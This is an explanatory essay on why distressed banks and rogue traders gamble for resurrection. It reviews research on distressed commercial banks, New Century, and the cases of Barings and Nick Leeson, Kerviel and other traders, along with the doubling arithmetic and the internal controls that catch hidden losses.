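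These obstacles explain why a bank would fail to add hedges, but not why Silicon Valley Bank got rid of nearly all the hedges it had. A bank may also refuse to sell bonds at a loss for the same reason that the bank in the worked example refuses to call in its loan. Fuster and colleagues found the reluctance to sell at a loss about twice as strong at banks whose regulatory capital ignored a loss until they sold the bond. That fits a wish to protect reported capital, which both a sound bank and an insolvent one might have.

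So the large banks were probably postponing their losses, while some of those with fragile funding may have been gambling. Data on individual trades at the fragile banks would help settle whether they were. A bank that sold its swaps but switched to shorter bonds probably wanted the accounting profit. Gambling would be a much better explanation if the bank sold its swaps and bought longer bonds while its own forecasts showed that a further rise in rates would ruin it.

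## Whether distressed banks gamble, and what holds them back

The Texas thrifts and Silicon Valley Bank are famous because they failed, so they don't show how common gambling for resurrection is among weak banks. To learn that, researchers have to follow weak banks before anyone knows which will fail. Ben-David and colleagues did this for American commercial banks and found that, on average, distress made them more careful.

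### What distressed commercial banks did

The study uses the quarterly reports that commercial banks file with regulators. It covers 15,915 banks in 1985–1994 and 8,131 in 2005–2014, periods that each include a banking crisis. It excludes thrifts, the institutions that made gambling for resurrection notorious.

A bank counted as distressed in a given quarter if it ranked in the bottom tenth on two measures. One was its equity as a share of assets, with a cut-off of about 6.0 percent in the first period and 7.7 percent in the second. The other was its Z-score:

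Z = (average return on assets + equity ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets.

The returns come from four quarters. The score is roughly the number of standard deviations by which returns would have to fall to use up the bank's equity. About 4 percent of the observations in the first period and 3 percent in the second met both conditions. Distressed banks were 21 to 23 percentage points more likely than other banks to fail within three years. (Across all banks, the failure rate was about 2 percent.)

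Distressed banks were losing about 7 percent of their equity every quarter, so their equity ratios would have fallen if they had done nothing. Instead, outside crises, their ratios rose over the next year by about 0.8 percentage points relative to other banks. That is a large rise, since distressed banks' equity averaged only 4.3 percent of assets in the first period. In 2009–2011 the rise was only about 0.3 points, except at banks that received capital from the government's rescue program, where it was about 0.8.

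The banks achieved this partly by shrinking. In the first period, distressed banks' assets fell by 8.3 percent over the year relative to other banks, their deposits by 9.3 percent and their staff by 7.1 percent. They cut their dividends by about a quarter and raised some new equity, mostly from parent companies. They also slightly lowered the interest rates they paid on deposits, whereas the gambling thrifts had raised theirs to attract money. The results were similar in the second period.

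Most measures of risk improved too. The average distressed bank's Z-score more than doubled in the first period, and its earnings became steadier. The share of loans that borrowers were repaying on time rose in the first period but not the second. Loans to the banks' own executives, an obvious way to abuse a failing bank, fell.

Some of this improvement may not be real. One terrible quarter can push a bank's Z-score into the bottom tenth, and a year later that quarter no longer counts, so the score can recover even if the bank changes nothing. Evergreening would also make loans look healthier and prop up reported equity. But a bank can't easily fake cuts in deposits, branches and employees, so the shrinkage is better evidence of caution than the risk measures.

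### How far the averages can be trusted

In the 2019 version of their paper, Ben-David and colleagues wrote that none of their results fitted a strategy of gambling for resurrection. They softened this in the 2020 version, claiming only that moral hazard doesn't dominate the behavior of the average distressed bank, and they gave three caveats. They consider it likely that some distressed banks gambled. Moral hazard may also have kept the others from cutting their risk even further. And banks may have taken risks that their reports don't reveal.

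The researchers think it unlikely that banks generally cut their visible risks while adding hidden ones, because they would have had to hide the added risks from their trading partners too. This argument is less convincing for some risks. A bank that dropped its interest rate hedges, as Silicon Valley Bank did, would barely have changed the measures of its visible risks until rates moved.

Survivorship could also bias the main results, which include a distressed bank only if it stayed open for another year. If the banks that gambled failed within that year, the remaining banks would look more careful than distressed banks as a whole were. Ben-David and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis over a single quarter, when fewer banks had time to fail, and found a similar rate of improvement.

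The banks that later failed had also cut their assets, debts and staff, generally by more than the distressed banks that survived. Their equity ratios still fell sharply, because they made large losses and most of them raised no new equity. In the first period, they did pay higher deposit rates than the other distressed banks. A bank that was gambling would do that to attract money, but so would a bank trying to keep nervous depositors.

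Roughly three-quarters of the distressed banks in the study were still open three years later, and for many, cutting costs and waiting was a reasonable way to survive. Their caution is therefore weak evidence of how a bank behaves when only a big win can save it. The behavior of the banks that failed is more relevant, and it is the study's strongest evidence against widespread gambling.

Evidence from outside banking is similar. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Gilje, who observed the risk of individual projects directly and found that non-financial firms chose safer ones as they approached distress. These firms had less to gain from gambling than banks do, because they had borrowed much less and their lenders had no deposit insurance.

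Other studies of banks disagree. Ben-David and colleagues review one that found that American banks whose share prices had slumped tended to move into riskier assets, and another that found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own owners and other big borrowers after the financial turmoil of August 2007. But American banks that lost money when oil prices fell in 2014 reduced their debts. In Italy, about a third of banks recovered after a large drop in profits, and these were the ones that had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers.

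### New Century's bet on house prices

Data on individual loans can reveal a gamble that would not show on a balance sheet. In *Going for broke*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2010) studied the internal records of New Century Financial, the second-largest subprime mortgage lender in the United States, which went bankrupt in 2007. The company funded itself with credit lines and bonds. It sold most of its mortgages but kept a growing share, about a fifth of new loans by 2005.

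When the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in 2004, New Century had to pay more on its debts, while many of its loans still paid a fixed rate. Landier and colleagues roughly estimate that the rise in rates over the next two years would have cut the market value of its equity from $1.3 billion to $1 billion. Borrowers with adjustable rates also became more likely to default as their payments went up.

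The researchers' main idea is that a weakened lender should prefer new loans that do well when its old loans do. Suppose a lender has debts of 100 and loans that will be worth 110 if house prices rise and 80 if they fall, with equal probability. The owner gets 10 or nothing, an average of 5. A new loan that gains 6 if prices rise and loses 10 if they fall would lose 2 on average, but the owner would then get 16 or nothing, an average of 8. A loan that loses 10 when prices rise and gains 6 when they fall would be just as risky by itself, but would leave the owner with nothing either way.

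New Century's lending fits this idea. In *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2012) report that interest-only loans rose from 2 to 20 percent of its new lending in 2004. Borrowers typically repaid no principal for the first two years, and then their payments jumped. Many would then need a new mortgage, which they could get only if their house had gained value. New Century also lent more, and made more of these loans, in areas where house prices tended to move with the value of its existing loans. Meanwhile, the share of its profits paid to shareholders rose from about 5 percent to 90 percent.

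Other explanations are possible. Landier and colleagues point out that the whole industry was moving toward loans with delayed repayment, so healthy lenders may have been making them too. In response, they report that, in a small group of lenders, those that had kept more loans on their books in 2003 made more delayed-repayment loans in 2005. But interest-only loans probably appealed most to buyers in expensive areas where prices were rising fast, and New Century may already have done much of its business in such areas, since California alone supplied over a fifth of its applications.

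In *The Worst of the Worst of the Worst*, Black (2015) objects that New Century was an accounting fraud, and that investigators of failed thrifts had refuted the gambling explanation in 1984. The jump in payouts is consistent with both gambling and looting, because shareholders might take money out of a firm in either case. The pattern of lending across areas is harder to explain as looting, since a looter has no particular reason to care whether new loans do well at the same time as old ones.

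It's also doubtful that New Century had little left to lose. Landier and colleagues argue that shareholders can favor bad bets long before a firm is close to insolvency. In their illustration, New Century has only a 3 percent chance of default, yet its shareholders would accept some investments that return 5 percentage points less than cash. But they value the equity at its market price of $3 billion, although the firm's assets exceeded its debts by only $2 billion, and they attribute the whole $3 billion to returns on the existing loans. At the interest rates of late 2004, this works only if those loans would lose more than their entire value in a default. More plausibly, the extra $1 billion reflected profits that investors expected from future lending, which would have given the shareholders a reason to be careful.

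### Banks that boom before they fail

Banks may take their worst risks well before they are in distress. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses balance sheets from about 37,000 American banks, excluding thrifts, from 1863 to 2024. More than 5,000 of these banks failed. The assets of failing banks grew by 34 percent after inflation between ten and three years before failure, then shrank over the last two years. Since 1959, their fastest-growing loans have been in real estate.

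This growth was probably not gambling for resurrection. Since 1959, failing banks' equity has dropped by about 8 percentage points of assets in the decade before they failed, so most of them must have had substantial equity to lose when that decade began. Correia and colleagues suggest that over-optimism about defaults may have caused the booms. The shrinkage just before failure matches what Ben-David and colleagues found.

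### How a valuable charter discourages gambling

The earlier worked example left out charter value, the future profit an owner loses if the bank closes. The bank owed 100 and could take a bet that added 24 to its assets with probability 0.2 and otherwise removed 26. The owner of a solvent bank took the bet if equity was below 6.

Now suppose that staying open is worth a further *C* to the owner. If the bank has assets of *S* and the owner declines the bet, the owner has *S* − 100 + *C*. A win leaves *S* − 76 + *C*, while a loss closes the bank and leaves nothing. The owner therefore bets when

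0.2 × (*S* − 76 + *C*) > *S* − 100 + *C*,

which simplifies to *S* − 100 < 6 − *C*. The left side is the bank's equity. A charter worth 5 therefore lowers the threshold from 6 to 1, so an owner with equity of 3 would now decline the bet. If the charter is worth 6 or more, no solvent owner takes it.

However, this works only if the owner can keep the charter by being careful. Suppose the bank's assets are 96 and regulators will close it unless it becomes solvent. Declining the bet is then worth nothing, because the owner loses the charter. Betting is worth 0.2 × (20 + 5), or 5, compared with 4 without the charter. The charter now makes the bet more attractive, because the owner can keep it only by winning.

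Evidence on solvent banks fits the first half of this argument. Ben-David and colleagues cite Keeley (1990), among others, who found that banks with less valuable charters take more risk. They add that a distressed bank's charter is likely to be worth little because its prospects are likely to be poor. Charter value alone would therefore predict more risk-taking at distressed banks than Ben-David and colleagues found.

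Varraso (2025), in *Banks' Maturity Choices and the Transmission of Interest-Rate Risk*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In this model, banks choose between safe short-term bonds and long-term assets that pay more but lose value when interest rates rise. Government insurance gives weak banks a reason to gamble on the long-term assets, but they choose fewer of them than strong banks do, because they want to protect their future profits. However, the model excludes zombie banks, which have the strongest reason to gamble, because any bank whose net worth falls below a set level defaults and closes at once.

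Varraso also found some support in American data. Banks that relied more on checking and savings deposits had a smaller gap between the maturities of their assets and debts, and they narrowed it more after an unexpected rise in interest rates. But heavy reliance on these deposits is only a rough sign of weakness, because a bank with few of them may have borrowed just as much elsewhere.

### Managers, creditors and supervisors

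A manager's job can discourage gambling much as a charter does, because the manager could lose it if the bank fails. Suppose a bank has equity of 3, no charter value, and a salaried manager who owns no shares. The owner would take the bet in the worked example, but the manager would rather decline because it brings an 80 percent chance of losing the job. A manager who expects to lose the job unless the bet wins would instead have a reason to take it. Career worries should therefore make managers careful while they still think they can save the bank, and may make them reckless after that.

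Ben-David and colleagues review several studies that found banks took more risk when shareholders had more control, which suggests that managers usually prefer less risk than shareholders do. In their own data, distressed banks with publicly traded shares behaved much like privately held ones, even though the owners of public banks tend to spread their money more widely and so can more easily bear a loss.

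Uninsured creditors can restrain a bank by withdrawing their funding. Distressed banks' non-deposit debt fell by around a fifth in a year relative to that of other banks, probably in part because lenders refused to renew their loans. If so, some of the banks' observed caution was involuntary.

Creditors are often slow to withdraw their money. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) point out in *Bank Failures* that even before deposit insurance, public accounts predicted which banks would fail, including those that suffered runs. Alert depositors would have withdrawn at the first bad signs. Insurance further weakens the restraint that withdrawals place on banks. In the modern data in *Failing Banks*, insured deposits flowed into failing banks in the five years before they failed. The average failing bank didn't use this money to keep growing, but a bank determined to gamble could have.

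Supervisors can stop a weak bank from paying dividends or taking brokered deposits. In 1991 Congress required them to step in earlier, and for the next few years distressed banks rebuilt their equity more than 50 percent faster than before. In 2005–2014 the pace was no faster than before the law, even though the law still applied. Distressed banks had been rebuilding their equity before 1991, and the results for 2005–2014 hold when the banks that the law directly restricted are excluded. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that economic forces besides regulation push distressed banks toward caution. That seems right, but ordinary supervision may still have mattered, because examiners were pressing weak banks long before 1991.

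### A few gamblers among many careful banks

Most of these findings can be true together, because an average across banks says little about where the losses come from. Imagine 100 distressed banks with assets of $100 million each. Ninety-five of them shrink to $90 million, and 15 of these fail anyway, each costing the insurer 10 percent of its assets. The other five double in size, gamble and fail, each costing 30 percent:

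| | Banks | Average change in assets | Failures | Cost to insurer ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful banks | 95 | −10% | 15 | 135 |
| Gamblers | 5 | +100% | 5 | 300 |
| All banks | 100 | −4.5% | 20 | 435 |

The average bank shrinks and most of the failures are careful banks, but the gamblers cause more than two-thirds of the loss.

Many thrifts in the 1980s had little charter value left, and their insurer couldn't afford to close them. The insurer of commercial banks could usually afford to act. These differences likely help explain why the best evidence of gambling comes from thrifts and the best evidence of caution comes from commercial banks.

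It is still unclear whether a few gamblers also caused much of the loss among commercial banks. To test this, researchers could rank failed banks by their cost to the insurer and check whether the most expensive ones kept growing after they became distressed.

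## How rogue traders turn small hidden losses into large ones

A sound bank can employ someone who is gambling for resurrection. A rogue trader makes trades that the employer hasn't authorized, and usually hides the losses. A trader who is caught hiding a loss will be fired and may go to prison. If the hidden loss doubles, the punishment may get somewhat worse, but the employer pays the extra money. Only a win big enough to cancel the loss removes the need to hide it.

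Rogue traders' punishments have had little relation to the sums they lost. Toshihide Iguchi went to prison for four years after losing $1.1 billion at the Japanese bank Daiwa, while John Rusnak got seven and a half years for losing $691 million at Allfirst, a bank in Baltimore. Travis Klein, a London trader for the Australian bank Macquarie, hid positions that cost his employer about $57.8 million. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority banned him from the industry and would have fined him £72,600, but dropped the fine because he showed that paying it would cause him serious hardship (*Final Notice*, 2024).

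A trader's incentives differ in one respect from those of the insolvent bank's owner in the worked example. The owner keeps everything above the bank's debts, so a bigger win is always better. A trader who only wants to avoid discovery needs to get back to zero and gains much less from going further. Such a trader may prefer a bet that will very probably win back a modest amount but occasionally loses a huge one.

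### The secret account at Barings

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. Its Singapore subsidiary began trading on SIMEX, the local futures exchange, on July 1, 1992, with Nick Leeson in charge of both the trading and the paperwork. Two days later he opened Account 88888. It was labeled an error account, which traders use to clear up small mistakes and should empty every day. Within about a week of starting, Leeson had the software changed to leave the account out of reports on market activity. This history comes from Brown and Steenbeek's *Doubling*, which draws largely on the official inquiries in Singapore and Britain.

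Leeson later said he first used the account to protect an inexperienced colleague who had made a costly mistake. The Independent's *'Act of kindness' led to Barings' fall* dates this to September 1992. But the Singapore inspectors found that many trades had already gone through the account in July, so his story is at best incomplete.

Leeson was authorized to arbitrage futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares. The buyer of a Nikkei future gains if the index rises, and the seller gains if it falls. When futures were cheaper in Singapore than in Osaka, he was supposed to buy in Singapore and sell in Osaka, making a small profit at little risk. In Account 88888, he took positions with no offsetting trade.

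He also used the account to manufacture profits. Shortly before the market closed, he would move trades into it from Barings' ordinary accounts, then adjust the prices so that the ordinary accounts gained and the secret one lost. Part of the hidden loss therefore came from creating the profits that made him a star. The subsidiary's reported net profit rose from S$2 million in 1992 to S$20 million in 1993. According to Shale in the magazine *Euromoney*, this protected him from outside interference.

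Leeson wrote that a rising market in July 1993 turned a £6 million loss in the account back into a profit. Brown and Steenbeek report that he always recovered his losses until October of that year. By December the account was down more than £20 million.

A losing futures position is harder to hide than a thrift's old mortgages because it uses up cash. The buyer and seller must each leave a deposit, called margin, with the exchange, and the losing side has to keep adding to it. Leeson found the cash in three places.

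Most of the money came from London. Leeson told head office that arbitrage needed a lot of money because both exchanges required margin, and that SIMEX was demanding some of it in advance. Managers in London generally believed they were lending the money to clients. The British finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that the managers never asked why they were apparently lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of only about £31 million (Hansard, 1995).

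Leeson also reduced the margin SIMEX required by recording false trades at the end of the day and reversing them the next morning. In an example from the Singapore inspectors, a client has sold 30,000 contracts and Account 88888 has bought 27,000, so Barings owes margin on 57,000. A false sale of 26,000 contracts from the account removes most of both positions from the exchange's records, leaving Barings owing margin on only 5,000.

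The rest came from selling options on the Nikkei, mostly in pairs called straddles. The seller of a straddle is paid upfront and keeps the money if the index stays about where it is, but can lose far more if the index moves sharply in either direction.

### From £200 million to £927 million

The Independent gives the losses from the official British inquiry for each period. The running totals below follow from those figures and the inquiry's final total of £827 million:

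| Period | Loss (£ millions) | Hidden total at the end (£ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 21 | 23 |
| January–June 1994 | 93 | 116 |
| July–December 1994 | 92 | 208 |
| January–February 1995 | 619 | 827 |

At the end of 1994, Barings had capital of about £350 million, so it could probably have survived the discovery of the account. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that Barings' draft accounts for the year showed a profit of £102 million, after setting aside the same amount for bonuses.

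Leeson's chances of recovering his losses had already worsened a great deal. If a trader makes only fair bets and keeps going until the hidden loss is either zero or £350 million, the expected final loss equals the starting loss. Someone who starts £20 million down therefore has a 20/350 chance, or about 6 percent, of ending £350 million down, and a 94 percent chance of recovering everything. The chance of recovery falls to 43 percent for someone who starts £200 million down. In both cases the trader would rather gamble than confess, but gambling exposes the bank to possible ruin instead of a loss it could survive.

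On January 17, 1995, an earthquake struck Kobe, Japan, and the Nikkei fell. Leeson had bought Nikkei contracts in both Osaka and Singapore, as the case study *Not Just One Man* explains, so the fall hurt him on both exchanges. His managers in London believed that he had sold in Singapore to balance his purchases in Osaka. Leeson kept buying until he held 49 percent of outstanding March Nikkei contracts on SIMEX. He was also betting that Japanese government bonds would fall.

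At one point in early February, Leeson had won back everything he had lost since New Year. In the last two weeks of the month, shares, bonds and options all moved against him, and a quarter of the eventual loss came on a single day. Barings couldn't meet its margin calls on February 23, and administrators took over three days later. The loss reached £827 million by February 27, and closing the remaining positions brought it to £927 million. The Dutch bank ING took over the group. The Singapore inspectors concluded that if someone had stopped Leeson at the end of January, the loss would have been about a quarter as large and Barings could probably have absorbed it.

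### The arithmetic of doubling

Leeson wrote that he had become "increasingly sure that my doubling up and doubling up would pay off". In its pure form, a doubling strategy means increasing the stake after each loss so that one win recovers everything. Take a gambler with 1,023 units who bets on a fair coin. The first stake is 1. After each loss the gambler doubles the stake, and after a win they stop. A win at any point pays for all the earlier losses and leaves 1 unit of profit:

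| Losses in a row | Total lost so far | Next stake | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 6 | 63 | 64 | 1/64 |
| 9 | 511 | 512 | 1/512 |
| 10 | 1,023 | none left | 1/1,024 |

Each run therefore wins 1 unit with probability 1,023/1,024 and otherwise loses 1,023. The average is zero:

(1,023/1,024) × 1 − (1/1,024) × 1,023 = 0.

Doubling doesn't improve the odds. It collects the losses into one rare event.

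If the gambler repeats this enough times with the same 1,023 units, handing over each win as profit, ruin becomes likely. The chance of surviving 1,000 runs is (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or about 38 percent, so the chance of ruin is about 62 percent. A bigger reserve only delays ruin. With 2,047 units, the gambler can survive ten losses in a row, and the chance of ruin over 1,000 runs falls to 39 percent, but the eventual loss is twice as large. Barings supplied this kind of reserve, and by the end it had sent its Singapore office about twice the group's capital.

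Until the bad run arrives, the trader looks skilled. Suppose 100 traders each make one run a day for 250 trading days. About 78 of them will finish the year with 250 profits and no losses, although none of them can predict a coin toss. A trader who bet a steady 1 unit a day would also average zero, but would typically end the year about 16 units up or down, which looks much worse than a perfect record.

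This works only if nobody sees the losses during a run. Over 250 runs, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will include six losses in a row, leaving the trader at least 63 units down while trying to make a profit of 1. A manager who saw that loss would have good reason to question the trading.

Brown and Steenbeek warn that doubling also undermines value at risk (VaR), a common measure of the loss a position should exceed only with a stated small probability. If that probability is 1 percent, a run of doubling has a VaR of zero, because it loses less than 0.1 percent of the time.

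The fair coin gives a trader better terms than a real market does. In a market, the trader pays costs on every trade, and other traders offer a lower price to anyone who has to sell a huge position quickly. At Barings, closing the positions added £100 million to the loss.

### Did Leeson really double?

Brown and Steenbeek tested for doubling in two ways. Their first test used the total number of contracts that everyone on SIMEX traded each day. Leeson lost money when the Nikkei fell or when bond futures rose. If he was doubling, trading should have increased on the day after such a loss, with no similar increase after a gain. They estimated

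volume today = α + β × (yesterday's Nikkei return − yesterday's bond futures return),

separately for days after Leeson's positions would have gained and days after they would have lost. For Nikkei futures, the estimates of β were:

| | After a gain | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| July–October 1994 | −375,000 | −399,000 |
| November 1994–collapse | +325,000 | −441,000 |
| Collapse–July 1995 | −6,000 | −252,000 |

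The estimate of −441,000 means that when the gap between the two returns was 1 percentage point worse for Leeson, traders bought and sold about 4,400 more contracts the next day. That is a large effect, since average daily volume was about 20,000 to 35,000 contracts. The estimate was also statistically significant, unlike the one for July–October. Brown and Steenbeek conclude that someone, probably Leeson, was doubling.

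The table supports this less firmly than they suggest. Trading responded to losses almost as strongly in July–October, though the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The bigger change was in trading after gains, which also seems to have increased in Leeson's last months. A nervous market might trade more after any large move, and these months included the earthquake. The same test on bond futures found no sign of doubling.

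Their other, more direct test uses the inspectors' daily records of Leeson's positions from late January 1995 until he left. His positions grew as his losses grew, and the relationship was significant at the 1 percent level. Any trader who steadily bought more in a falling market would produce the same correlation, so it is not enough by itself to show that he was responding to losses. But Leeson's only sales in the period were modest and came when he was ahead. This is good evidence that losses led him to raise his stakes, even if he did not exactly double them.

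Leeson defended his buying as an attempt to push the market up, but there is little evidence that it did. From November until the earthquake, Nikkei futures cost on average about half a point more in Singapore than in Osaka, when the index was well over 15,000. A gap of about the same size remained after he left. However, arbitrage by other traders could have spread any effect to both exchanges, and this comparison would then miss it.

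### Six other cases

Four other banks suffered well-known losses of this kind between 1995 and 2011. Two smaller cases are more recent:

| Bank and trader | Hidden for | Loss | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daiwa, Toshihide Iguchi | 11 years, to 1995 | $1.1 billion | He confessed in a letter to the bank's president |
| Allfirst, John Rusnak | About 5 years, to 2002 | $691 million | Staff tried to confirm his trades with the other banks |
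| Société Générale, Jérôme Kerviel | 2–3 years, to 2008 | €4.9 billion | A supposed trading partner did not recognize a trade |
| UBS, Kweku Adoboli | 3 years, to 2011 | $2.3 billion | He confessed after staff questioned his trades |
| Macquarie, Travis Klein | 20 months, to 2022 | $57.8 million | A routine report showed that he had exceeded a risk limit |
| Shinhan, a trader and his department head | 2 months, in 2024 | 130 billion won (about $95 million) | Staff closed the quarterly accounts |

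The British regulator blamed serious weaknesses in UBS's controls and fined the bank £29.7 million, according to Alexander-Webber's *Adoboli's rogue trading highlights significant failings at UBS*.

In June 2020, after Klein lost money on trades in freight prices, his supervisors told him to reduce his risk and take no new positions for two weeks. He believed the market was too thin to reduce the risk within days, although he later accepted that he could have done it within weeks. He told the Financial Conduct Authority that he felt he couldn't disappoint his supervisors, so he recorded false trades, eventually 426 of them, that made the risk appear to be gone. By keeping positions he had been told to reduce, he was betting with the bank's money, even if he didn't think of it that way.

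At the South Korean broker Shinhan, the sequence took only weeks. Its desk for exchange-traded funds (funds bought and sold like shares) lost money on unauthorized futures when the Korean market plunged on August 5, 2024. The desk reportedly made the loss worse by trading further to cover it (*Shinhan Securities CEO offers 'sincere apology' for $95 million ETF scandal*). Financial News reports that the trader and his department head then recorded a fictitious deal showing a profit of 130 billion won. In June 2025 a court sentenced each of them to three years in prison. An appeal court cut both sentences to two and a half years in October (Asia Business Daily, *Shinhan Investment Employees Who Hid 130 Billion Won Loss Receive Reduced Sentences*).

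How long a trader hides losses is a poor guide to how large they become. Iguchi took 11 years to lose $1.1 billion, while Leeson lost most of his £827 million in two months. The table can't show how often this kind of gamble fails, because a trader who hides a loss, wins it back and stops will probably never appear in such a table. If the odds are similar to those calculated above, there may be many such traders.

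### Why traders keep going

The British inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives, because it had serious difficulty getting information from Singapore and Leeson declined to cooperate. Several explanations fit at least part of what he did.

Brown and Steenbeek cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people take greater risks to escape losses than to secure gains. In their prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some starting point, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. If someone must choose between losing $750 for certain and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000, the average loss is the same. If a loss of *x* dollars hurts by *x*^0.88, a common estimate, the certain loss scores 339 and the gamble scores 0.75 × 437, or 327. The gamble hurts less, so they take it. A trader who must either confess a loss or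 keep trading faces a similar choice.

Prospect theory would apply even to people who pay for their own losses, so it may explain why a trader accepts bad odds when their own future is at stake. But we don't need it to explain why a trader with a hidden loss gambles, because the employer pays for most of any further loss. It also doesn't explain why most traders who lose money report it.

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In a 1976 experiment by psychologist Barry Staw, business students gave more money to a struggling division if they had picked it themselves. This fits a trader who keeps buying to prove that the original trade was right. It fits Leeson's own account less well, because in it the first loss was a colleague's and he had no decision of his own to defend. Studying traders who have openly reported a loss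 and still hold the position could help separate this motive from the fear of discovery. If they also raise their stakes, concealment can't be the whole explanation.

Explanations based on losses don't fit Kerviel's case well. At the end of 2007 he was hiding a gain of more than €1 billion, which he couldn't have made within his trading limits. He then placed even larger bets, which led to the €4.9 billion loss.

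Bonuses can explain why a trader with no loss to recover starts gambling. Suppose the gambler with the coin works for a bank and receives 10 percent of reported profits. In the 78 percent of years without a disaster, the bank pays him a bonus of 25 units, even though its average profit before bonuses is zero. A case at Lloyds, a British bank, seems to have been about pay. Lloyds fired a trader, Frank Kornmann, for falsifying records to hide losing positions. *Lloyds rogue trader fired bonus scam exposed*, in Professional Adviser, describes this as a scheme to inflate his bonus. But once the loss is large enough to end a trader's career, next year's bonus must matter much less to him than keeping the loss hidden.

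Bonuses also affect the people who are supposed to supervise traders. Gordon Brown, the opposition's finance spokesman, told Parliament that senior pay throughout Barings depended heavily on profits from derivatives, such as the futures and options that Leeson traded. Leeson's arbitrage seemed to produce more than 60 percent of the group's worldwide revenue from derivatives. Such large profits should have looked suspicious because the arbitrage was supposed to be nearly riskless, but Leeson's boss in London called him a "turbo arbitrageur". Internal auditors recommended in 1994 that Leeson stop running the paperwork for his own trades, but Barings did not make the change.

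The Singapore inspectors were harsher than the British inquiry. The Independent reports that they concluded Barings' managers could have stayed ignorant of Account 88888 only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth". They also suggested that Peter Norris, who ran the securities business, would not have wanted a larger failure to come out because he had taken over after losses of £11 million under his predecessor.

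Brown and Steenbeek also cite a suggestion from Edward Kane and Kimberly DeTrask that the managers may have known about the bets and let them grow as the only chance of avoiding disaster. In that case, Barings itself would have been gambling for resurrection. There is no direct evidence for this, and the timing makes it less likely for most of the period. At the end of January 1995 the hidden loss was probably around 60 percent of the bank's capital, so shareholders who knew about it would have had good reason to stop Leeson, though a manager who expected to lose their job over the loss would have had less reason to do so.

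## Which controls stop a losing trader

A trader who is hiding a loss will lie to anyone who asks, so the employer needs evidence that the trader can't edit. Barings, Société Générale and UBS all had some controls, but most of these failed because they relied at some point on the trader's own records or explanations.

### Separating trading from record-keeping

The most basic control is to have one person make the trades and another record and pay for them. A trader who wants to hide a position then has to fool or recruit a colleague. Leeson did both jobs in Singapore, so he could run Account 88888 without help. An independent clerk would have had to send the exchange money for an account that belonged to no client, and so would have had reason to ask whose account it was.

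Société Générale separated the two jobs on its organization chart. The assistant who entered trades for Kerviel reported to the operations division and was supposed to be the first check on him. But *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, found that the assistant had entered almost 15 percent of Kerviel's fictitious trades. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but couldn't question the assistant during the criminal investigation, so they left the matter to the courts.

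UBS also had a separate operations division, but its staff rarely challenged traders' explanations for discrepancies, according to a 2012 notice from the Financial Conduct Authority's predecessor. They concentrated on helping traders clear the discrepancies up, and some hoped to become traders themselves. Junior staff expected Adoboli's desk to produce a lot of discrepancies, so they didn't investigate when it did. Separating operations from trading makes fraud harder only if operations staff have both the authority and a reason to challenge traders.

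### Asking the other side of the trade

A real trade has another party, and the bank can ask them to confirm it. This should catch an invented trade, provided the bank contacts the other party directly and quickly.

Kerviel hid his real positions by entering fictitious trades that appeared to offset them. The inspectors identified 947 of these. He gave many of them a start date well in the future. By market custom, banks confirmed such trades only a few days before they took effect, so he could cancel each one before it was confirmed and replace it with another. He also used pairs of fictitious trades to hide profits. On March 1, 2007, for instance, he recorded buying 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and selling them at €53, an invented loss of €22.7 million that cancelled out part of a real gain.

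Société Générale had no check on cancelled or altered trades. Other checks raised 93 alarms, according to *Risk*'s *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, but staff accepted Kerviel's answers too readily. He backed up some of the answers with forged emails. The fraud came to light when the accounting department was working out how much capital the bank needed in case its trading partners defaulted, which depended on whether those partners were real.

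UBS's trading system let Adoboli list the other party to a trade as "internal", without naming the part of the bank or creating a matching entry there. A rule that rejected internal trades without a matching entry would have blocked this method, though he had others.

### Following the cash

A trader who hides losses with fictitious trades still needs real cash to meet margin calls. A limit on how much cash a trading office can draw therefore works even if the bank believes everything the trader says about the positions.

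Barings set no such limit on its Singapore office, which by the end had received twice the group's capital. The Singapore inspectors found that London received details of the margin calls on all of Barings' Singapore trades every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. But nobody checked the requests for money against the known trades, and the credit committee never formally reviewed what managers took to be loans to clients.

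An outside limit might also have helped. British banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on an exposure of more than 25 percent of their capital. Hansard (1995), the record of parliamentary debates, reports that the Bank of England gave Barings an "informal concession" from this rule in 1993 and took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The official inquiry couldn't determine whether the delay contributed to the collapse.

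If Barings had capped its funding of the Singapore office at a quarter of the bank's capital, or about £88 million, the cap could have taken effect in the first half of 1994. Leeson's hidden losses passed that level then, when they were about a tenth of what they eventually became. The cap might have taken effect somewhat later, because he also raised cash by selling options. The drawback is that genuine arbitrage sometimes needs a lot of cash at short notice. A good compromise would be to let the office exceed the cap only after someone in London had matched the request to real trades.

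Kerviel's cash flows were harder to spot because Société Générale combined them with those of other traders. In November 2007, up to 60 percent of the security deposits his division owed its broker in Frankfurt were for his main account, but the staff who arranged the deposits only had to cover the total. A monthly breakdown of the costs went to a manager five levels above him, who was too senior to study it in detail. His two immediate managers didn't receive it.

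A cap on outflows would also have missed much of the evidence, because Kerviel ended 2007 with a large hidden gain. His main account showed €1.3 billion in excess cash around the end of the year, and his manager never analyzed it. Supervisors should examine unexplained inflows as closely as outflows.

### Sending the trader on leave

Compulsory leave puts someone else in charge of a trader's positions for a week or two. It is most useful against a fraud that needs constant attention. Kerviel had to keep cancelling fictitious trades before anyone tried to confirm them, and he had to be available to answer colleagues' questions. If he had been away without access to the bank's computers, some of those trades might have reached the confirmation stage.

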